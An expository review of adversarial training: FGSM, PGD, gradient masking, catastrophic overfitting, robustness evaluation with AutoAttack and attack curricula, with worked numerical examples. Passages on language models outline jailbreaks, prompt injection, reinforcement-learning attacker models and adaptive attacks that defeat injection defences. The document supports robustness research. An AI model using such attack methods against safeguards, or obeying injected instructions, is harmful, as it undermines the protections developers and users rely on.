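# Adversarial training against adaptive and progressively harder attackers: generalisation and convergence

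## What is min-max adversarial training, and what can "generalise" mean?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust to inputs chosen to make it fail. An attacker, which may be a short algorithm or a second model, searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. Training then adjusts the model, here called the defender, to do better on those inputs, and the search starts again. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers and have since applied it to simulated robots, Go programs and language models.

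Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the weakness that adversarial training addresses. They could make a neural network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples and still study why they exist, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

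### The objective and the threat model

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker can cause near that input:

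$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker takes an input x with label y from the data distribution D and picks the perturbation δ in an allowed set S that raises the loss most. The expectation averages the resulting losses, and the outer minimisation looks for the parameters that make this average as low as possible. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input, and it chooses after the parameters are set. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the min-max form to work from 2015 and treats the version by Mądry and colleagues as the standard one.

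If this objective is close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation can fool the model on data of that kind. This guarantee applies to the true maximum, but an attack on a deep network only approximates that maximum.

The set S is part of the threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal might be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. For images, the usual limit on capability is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under attack, means little without these details. An attack that exceeds the stated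 limits may reveal something useful about a defence, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as breaking the defence, which was claimed to work only within those limits. They concede that small pixel changes match real threats poorly, but argue that they are worth studying because a model that is not robust to them will almost certainly not be robust under more realistic conditions.

### FGSM, with an example by hand

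Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks in a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would increase the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

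A classifier with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −1), so that it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The input (1, 0.5) belongs to class +1 and has a score of 1.5. This score is the margin, and the prediction is correct as long as the margin is positive. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, the most harmful change lowers x₁ by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε, and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces it by another ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 1.5 − 3ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can reach (0.7, 0.8), where the margin is 0.6 and the prediction is still correct. At ε = 0.6, the attacker can reach (0.4, 1.1), where the margin is −0.3 and the prediction is wrong.

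The factor 3 is the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1. An attacker can lower a linear classifier's margin by ε times that sum, which grows with the number of inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was also the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks, which they considered too close to linear to resist such changes. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

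They also trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses. Its error rate under FGSM was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The effects of random changes on the score mostly cancel out, whereas the attacker chooses changes that all push the score in the same direction.

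### PGD and one round of training

For a linear classifier FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. A deep network's loss surface bends, so the direction that looks worst at the original image may be a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

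The symbol Π stands for projection back into the allowed set. With a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its starting value. If a pixel started at 0.5, ε is 0.3 and a step moves it to 0.83, the projection sets it to 0.8.

One training iteration in the procedure of Mądry and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
2. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of each image and run PGD against the current parameters.
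3. Put the perturbed images in place of the originals and keep the correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, holding the perturbed images fixed, and take an ordinary descent step.

The attack on the next batch then runs against the new parameters. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

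The two-input classifier also shows what the fourth step achieves. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 1, a descent step at the attacked point (0.4, 1.1) changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.23, −0.37). The worst-case margin at ε = 0.6 rises from −0.3 to about 0.49, so the attack fails. The same step at the clean point (1, 0.5) gives weights of about (2.18, −0.91) and a worst-case margin of about −0.13, so the attack still succeeds. Training on the attacked point did better because it shrank the second weight much more, and that weight had lowered the margin at the clean point and let the attacker lower it further.

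Holding the perturbed images fixed needs justification, because changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a descent direction for the whole problem if the loss is smooth. The theorem does not strictly apply, because neural networks with common components do not meet the smoothness condition and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They supported the practice empirically by showing that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

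Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because every parameter update needs several extra passes through the network. Bai and colleagues give a range of 3 to 30 times as much. Accuracy on clean images can also fall. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Network size also mattered, as their small networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image when trained against PGD.

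### Attackers that learn

PGD begins its search anew for each image. In many other settings the attacker is itself a trained model, and what it can do depends on how well its own training went. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained control policies for simulated robots while a second policy applied forces to upset them, for example by pushing on the foot of a one-legged hopper. If μ is the defender's policy, ν the attacker's policy and R the defender's expected total reward, the objective becomes

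$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\; R(\mu, \nu)$$

This is the same problem with the sign reversed, because the defender now maximises reward instead of minimising loss. The attacker's reward is −R, so the game is zero-sum. The threat model specifies where the attacker may push and with what force. The defender trains for some iterations against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against a frozen defender, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues warned that a defender facing a permanently fixed attacker could overfit to that attacker's actions.

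Language models face two main kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer designed it to refuse, such as giving harmful information. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's intent.

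Text consists of discrete tokens, so small gradient steps fit it badly, and the attacker is often another language model that improves by reinforcement learning. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, wrote out the objectives for jailbreaks. A judge model gives each response a score A between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfils a harmful request. The attacker seeks a high A. The defender maximises the sum of two averages:

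$$\max_{\theta_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\,[\,1 - A\,] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\,[\,H\,]$$

Here θ_D is the defender's parameters and H measures how helpful its answers to harmless requests are. Without the second term, a defender could do perfectly by refusing everything. An image classifier needs no such term, because every attacked image still has a correct label to predict. The attacker also earns reward for well-formed prompts, so the two sides' rewards no longer sum to zero and the min-max formula describes the contest only loosely. This mismatch complicates any claim that the two models have reached an equilibrium.

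### Four kinds of generalisation

A defender's robustness to its training attacks on its training inputs is weak evidence that it will be robust elsewhere. Robustness can generalise, or fail to, in four separate ways.

A model trained to resist an attack on its training inputs may not resist the same attack on new inputs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training lowered the loss on attacked training images but raised it on attacked test images. The attack was the same on both sets, so a weak attack cannot explain the gap.

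Robustness may also fail against a stronger search within the same threat model, where the attacker has the same limits but uses more steps, more random starts or a better algorithm. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell modestly, from 50.0% under the 7-step PGD used in training to 45.8% under 20 steps. FGSM training can fail far more abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports runs in which accuracy under PGD on the training images suddenly dropped to 0%, so unfamiliar inputs were not the cause.

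New kinds of attack change the threat model by using larger perturbations, a different measure of distance, or another type of distortion. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 89.3% of test images correctly under a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, but its accuracy fell sharply when ε slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested existing image defences on attacks not used in their training and found little robustness.

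Lastly, an attacker may train against the finished defender, either from scratch or by continuing its earlier training. To withstand this, the defender must have learned more than how to beat its past opponents. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, a superhuman Go program whose developer had added positions from a known attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program, without changing the rules of Go or the attacker's access. This further training took 8% of the computation spent on the defence and raised the attacker's win rate to 92%.

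This last test overlaps with stronger search, since both can stay within one threat model, but they differ in what the attacker keeps from earlier attacks. PGD adapts to whatever network it is run on, so even a routine PGD test uses attacks made for the finished defender. A learned attacker with frozen weights only repeats what worked before, so a defender can score perfectly against it and still be easy for another attacker to beat.

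Both tests call for an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The paper compares it to evaluation on test data. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they need a new adaptive attack, just as they would need a new test set after tuning a model on the old one. In language models, the choice of test can change whether a defence appears to work. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta-SecAlign, a model trained on simulated prompt injections, had single-digit attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks and rates above 95% under the strongest adaptive ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of tasks on which at least one of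 a stated number of attempts does.

### Two kinds of attack curriculum

An attack curriculum is a training schedule in which the attacks grow harder, and not every form of adversarial training has one. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes a common practice for language-model agents in which developers run an automated attacker against the original model, collect the prompt injections that work, and train on them. Those injections are not adapted to the model as training changes it. PGD training with fixed settings attacks the current parameters at every training step, but the number of attack steps stays constant.

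Some curricula follow a preset rule. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) measured the strength of an attack by its number of PGD steps. Training began with clean images. The number of steps rose by one, up to a chosen maximum, whenever accuracy on held-out images had not improved for ten passes through the data. This accuracy was measured against every attack up to the current strength. The defender's progress determined when the attacks got stronger, but their order and final strength were fixed in advance. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) instead used a timetable that required attacks to come closer to a local maximum of the loss as training went on.

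Other curricula arise because the attacker learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes an attacker that trains at the same time as a varied group of defenders. The attacker earns reward for valid attacks that succeed, and the defenders earn reward for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning reward, and the attacker has to find others. No one has to specify beforehand what a harder attack looks like. This suits language, which has no obvious equivalent of adding a PGD step.

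The drawback is that a learning attacker may not become stronger. When Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, several attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, and the researchers suspected that these attackers had got stuck in local optima. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that an attacker that trained alone drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. Bullwinkel and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their attacker practised against a fixed model, first with single messages and then with whole conversations, before attacker and defender trained in alternation. They trained the attacker first because the defender would otherwise have dominated.

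## How can one tell whether the attack used in training is strong enough?

During adversarial training, developers monitor the loss on the perturbations that the attack found, but worse perturbations may exist. A low loss can mean that the defender resists everything the threat model allows, or that the attack misses the perturbations that would work. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training can end either way, because the parameters it adjusts also affect how well the attack performs. Training can lower the loss by making the defender robust or by distorting the loss surface so that the gradient leads the attack to harmless points. Tramèr and colleagues compared this distortion to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted.

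### Measuring the attack with FOSC

Wang and colleagues' First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) measures how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation. It is the amount of loss the attacker could still gain within the allowed set if the loss were linear around the current point. The length of the gradient would not work as a measure because, although it is zero at a peak inside the set, the worst perturbation often lies on the edge, where the loss would keep rising if the attacker could go further.

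Let δ be the current perturbation, g the gradient of the loss at the attacked input x + δ, and δ′ any other allowed perturbation. On a straight slope, moving from δ to δ′ changes the loss by the inner product ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩. FOSC is the largest such change:

$$c \;=\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle \delta' - \delta,\, g\rangle \;=\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle \delta',\, g\rangle \;-\; \langle \delta,\, g\rangle \;=\; \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta,\, g\rangle$$

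The last step holds because the δ′ that maximises a linear function with gradient g is the FGSM perturbation, which increases the function by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FOSC is never negative, because δ′ = δ is allowed and gives zero.

Suppose g = (0.6, −0.2) and ε = 0.1, so that ε‖g‖₁ = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For the perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.05), the inner product is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, so FOSC is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. All of this comes from the second coordinate, which is 0.05 but should be −0.1. If the attack moves it there and the gradient stays the same, the inner product rises by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to 0.08, and FOSC falls to 0. In general, FOSC is zero when every coordinate with a non-zero gradient has reached its limit in the direction that increases the loss, or when the gradient is zero.

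To test the measure, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and used the same attack on its test images. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC approached zero, accuracy fell and loss rose, both roughly linearly. They also tracked 20 individual images through the attack. FOSC fell steadily towards zero on all of them, but the loss levelled off at very different values, so no one loss threshold could have shown when an attack was finished.

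Wang and colleagues then tested whether FOSC in the last epoch (the final pass through the training data) is related to the finished model's robustness. With 20 PGD steps, they varied the step size from ε down to ε/8. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust models, and the FOSC values of their training attacks were also the most concentrated near zero. With the step size at ε/6, raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 had little effect on robustness or FOSC. The loss distributions looked almost the same in every setting, so the loss could not have been used to identify the more robust models. This comparison covers only a few settings of one method on one dataset. They also found that strong attacks early in training could reduce the final robustness, which led to their training schedule.

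A FOSC of zero means only that no small move within the allowed set raises the loss to first order. The attack may have stopped on a plateau, or on a low peak while a higher one lies elsewhere in the set. FOSC cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so it approaches zero as the gradient g does, wherever the attack is. If g = (0, 0), even the unperturbed image has a FOSC of 0.

Such plateaus occur in practice. A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and very large logits make the usual cross-entropy loss almost flat. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly every gradient entry was exactly zero. An improved form of PGD lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while a combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing all the logits by a constant,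 which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that comes from uninformative gradients. Either a flat or a jagged loss surface can cause it, and FOSC tends to rise on a jagged one. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used FOSC to detect masking. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. In two CIFAR-100 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the run with masking had higher robust accuracy under 10-step PGD (28.7% against 24.4%) but much lower accuracy under the same combination of four attacks (10.4% against 20.3%). FOSC had jumped during the masked run while PGD accuracy barely moved. Masking appeared in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, in seven of ten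 with 256 and in none with 512. A high FOSC is therefore good evidence that the attack is working poorly, although an attack can also be weak when FOSC is low.

### Gradient masking in single-step training

Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs with a single-step attack, a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class with the lowest score. This attack reached 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's loss surface had become sharply curved close to each image, so the gradient there gave little information about the loss further away. The gradients had not vanished, since their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

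A random step was enough to escape the curved region. The plain single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of test images. When Tramèr and colleagues used half of the allowed perturbation for a random step and then followed the gradient, errors rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps caused errors on only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the clean image.

Perturbations computed on another network, an undefended Inception v4, revealed the same fault. They caused errors on 36.3% of images, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed on the defended network itself. An attacker who knows the defended network should do at least as well as one who does not, so the higher error rate from the other network's perturbations is a sign of masking.

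Ensemble Adversarial Training takes some of its training perturbations from other networks with frozen weights, so training the defender cannot weaken them. It reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%, but multi-step attacks on the defended network's own weights still succeeded about as often as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also work for many epochs and then fail within one, a failure that *Fast is better than free* named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded a case on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then FGSM had been nearly as strong as PGD, and the average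 PGD loss had never been more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the change to the shape of the loss surface. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. Alignment is 1 when the loss is linear around the image, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, and near 0 when the two gradients point in almost unrelated directions. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. A network with a single layer of four filters also collapsed, so depth is not the cause. One of its filters had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

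The training loss shows almost no sign of this. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but the model lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Because the loss hardly changes in that direction, training does little to push the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops.

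Researchers disagree about why random starts help. In *Fast is better than free*, FGSM training that started from the clean image ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. Starting from a random point, with a step of 10/255, gave 46.1% after about 12 minutes of training, but accuracy collapsed again with a step of 16/255. The paper concluded that training does not need strong attacks, provided that the perturbations cover the whole allowed set rather than only its corners, where each pixel changes by exactly ε.

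Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by forcing PGD perturbations to the corners during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a straight-line approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 supported this argument, reaching 45.4% against 45.6% for training with random starts, with early stopping in both cases.

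*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different account, in which random starts help a model recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts stayed robust when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Whichever account is right, random starts do not always prevent collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that random starts delayed it from about the 20th epoch to the 70th, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed it despite random starts once ε reached 10/255. They avoided it with GradAlign, a penalty on poor gradient alignment, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger ε, so the problem is not confined to single-step attacks.

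### SORA and the size of the step

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to the fixed length of the attack's step. They tested a collapsed network, trained with ε = 8/255, against FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the smaller change should be easier to resist. They call this uneven accuracy along the attack direction epsilon overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also treats the collapse as overfitting, but to a trigger, as in backdoor attacks, where a model learns to react to a planted pattern.

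SORA adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and p its sign, the direction of an FGSM step. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the loss after a step of length α is approximately

$$L(x + \alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^{T} H p$$

When the surface bends downwards along p, this expression peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁ / (pᵀHp). Computing H would cost too much, but the gradient g′ at the attacked image contains the needed information, and the weight update produces it at almost no extra cost. Since g′ ≈ g + αHp, the curvature pᵀHp is about (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α, and substitution gives

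$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^{T} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

On a straight slope, the two gradients agree, v equals 1 and the best step is as long as the method permits. As the surface bends, v falls and the step shortens. In practice, SORA replaces the numerator with 0.02, uses a running average of v from earlier batches, and caps the step at 2ε, which is about 0.063 when ε = 8/255. A v of 0.5 gives a step of 0.04, and a v of 0 gives 0.02. Each colour value of each pixel then gets its own random step between zero and α*.

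The same two gradients provide an early warning through their cosine, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan saw a similar decline in the cosine over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. A developer who checks only once per epoch could miss either decline.

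SORA helped most where other fast methods collapsed. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, its robust accuracy under the four-attack combination was 35.5%, while two earlier methods, N-FGSM and AAER, both had 1.9%. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, where those two methods had not collapsed, SORA had 18.6%, N-FGSM 15.5% and AAER 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the longest permitted step almost throughout, so it adapted little. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step on PathMNIST, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.4%, which suggests that SORA's robustness there came mostly from the adaptive step. The 45.6% is also ten points higher than SORA's accuracy under the four-attack combination, so ten PGD steps can overstate the robustness of a model that has not collapsed.

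### Checks with other attacks

The simplest outside check is to run the attack with more steps, which reveals whether the training attack stopped too soon. *Fast is better than free* did this on a small scale during training, running PGD on one small batch of training images and stopping when accuracy dropped. This preserved a model with 38.9% robust accuracy from a run that would have ended at 0%. A check with too few steps can mislead, however. In Pan's collapsed model, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the model.

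Random restarts run the attack again from other points in the allowed set and keep the worst result for each image. They reveal when an attack stopped at a low local maximum of the loss or in a region around the clean image where the loss surface is distorted. For the ImageNet models that *Fast is better than free* trained with FGSM, using ten restarts instead of one lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a single 50-step attack rarely got stuck.

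Neither check helps if the step size or the loss is wrong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps give no better results. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

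They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with their difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that the model still labels correctly, DLR is the gap between the two highest logits divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest, with a minus sign. Logits of 10, 6 and 2 give −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5, but it makes the cross-entropy loss so close to zero that a computer rounds its gradient to zero.

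AutoAttack, the four-attack combination used in the comparisons above, runs APGD with each loss and adds two attacks of other kinds. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models whose predictions involve no randomness:

| Attack | How it searches | Failure it can reveal | Models where it went below the published robust accuracy | Largest gap to the best of the four |
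|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps of self-adjusting size | Poorly chosen step size | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD with DLR | The same steps, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes | Gradients that vanish because logits are large | 45 of 49 | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Gradients of the logits, used to find the smallest change that alters the label | Search that fails because of the loss function | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
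| Square Attack | Random changes, judged only by the model's output scores | Masked gradients, flat or jagged | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The last column shows why relying on a single attack is risky. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.0% with the DLR loss. Another had 79.3% accuracy, which FAB did not lower and Square Attack lowered to 20.4%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.5%, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

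Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is the most direct test for gradient masking. In the masked TRADES run, it reduced accuracy to 12.2%, while 10-step PGD reduced it only to 28.7%. But if Square Attack fails to lower accuracy further than a gradient-based attack, that proves little, because it is usually weaker when gradients are informative. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, it reduced accuracy to 53.1%, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 44.3%.

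AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of the 49 models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. PGD-based adversarial training held up fairly well. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% robust accuracy, compared with the published 47.0% that Croce and Hein list.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since a stronger attack may always exist. To allow for this, RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

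For very small networks, an exact calculation of robust accuracy can replace the estimate from an attack. *Fast is better than free* used integer programming to do this for small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by 0.7 points for a network trained with FGSM from random starts (97.5% against a true 96.8%) and by about 1 point for one trained with PGD (97.7% against 96.7%). At ε = 0.3, the calculation was too large to finish in reasonable time.

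## Do attacks that grow harder during training give lasting robustness?

Training that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them on a preset schedule might succeed where training on strong attacks from the start would stall. The defender might also label more clean inputs correctly. But its robustness would last only if it also resisted attacks stronger than any it was trained on. Published results often don't separate these three benefits, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

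### Lessons, forgetting and batch mixing

Curriculum Adversarial Training (Cai et al.) trains in stages called lessons, adding one PGD step to the attack whenever the defender stops improving on held-out images. Lesson k uses k steps of size ε/k, starting from the clean image, so later attacks follow the loss surface more closely but reach no further. Before each new lesson, the algorithm restores the best parameters it had before the stall. The final lesson used 7 steps on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, and 10 steps on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with ε = 12/255.

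Training on the lessons alone made networks lose robustness to earlier, weaker attacks. After lesson 7 on SVHN, a ResNet-50 network labelled almost 100% of images correctly under six-step PGD. During lesson 9, its accuracy under the same attack fell below 10%, so an attacker could have beaten the network with a weaker attack than the one it was then training against.

Cai and colleagues responded with batch mixing, in which every batch contains equal shares of images attacked with each number of steps used so far. This raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack in the curriculum from 10.7% to 79.0% on SVHN and from 67.5% to 73.4% on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 network had little robustness beyond the attacks used in training. Its accuracy was only 2.85% under a wider set that included PGD with up to 100 steps.

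### Where the gain came from

To deal with stronger attacks, Cai and colleagues added quantisation, which rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before the network classifies the image. The levels are about 16/255 apart, and on CIFAR-10 the attacker can change a value by at most 8/255 in either direction, so it can usually choose between only two levels. Cai and colleagues reasoned that a strong attack would then often produce the same rounded image as a weak one. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so two choices for each still give 2³⁰⁷² possible images.

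Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much depended on the rounding. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every test attack: PGD with 13 different step counts, the Carlini-Wagner attack (a strong iterative attack), and attacks transferred from other networks.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, quantised | DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-161, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
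| PGD with a fixed number of steps | 45.39% | 46.27% | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Batch mixing without lessons | 38.69% | 39.90% | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Lessons without batch mixing | 41.09% | 62.78% | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Lessons with batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 1.20% | 69.27% |

The headline gain in robust accuracy, from 46.18% to 69.27%, compares fixed PGD training without quantisation to the full method, which includes quantisation. Without quantisation, both versions of the curriculum were less robust than fixed PGD training. The curriculum did help when combined with quantisation, since removing it lowered DenseNet-161's robust accuracy from 69.27% to 35.33%.

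On SVHN, the headline gain from 40.38% to 75.66% compares different architectures, since the lower figure is for DenseNet-161 and the higher one is for ResNet-50. DenseNet-161 itself improved from 40.38% to 74.58%, and quantisation without any curriculum raised it to 61.86%. Without quantisation, the curriculum left both networks with almost no robustness, at 0.00% and 0.01%.

Rounding can also cause gradient masking, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that ignores the rounding targets a different model from the one it has to fool. Cai and colleagues do not explain how they handled this in their attacks, although they acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken quantisation when it was the only defence. The transferred attacks in their test set avoid the problem, but transferred attacks are often weaker.

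One year later, Wang and colleagues tested a model labelled "Curriculum" on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 46.06% under 20-step PGD and 42.28% under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, far below the earlier 69.27%. Differences in architecture explain little of this gap. Fixed PGD training had given 45.8% on a Wide ResNet, the architecture Wang and colleagues used, and about the same on the two networks Cai and colleagues used. The full curriculum also gave similar results on both of those networks.

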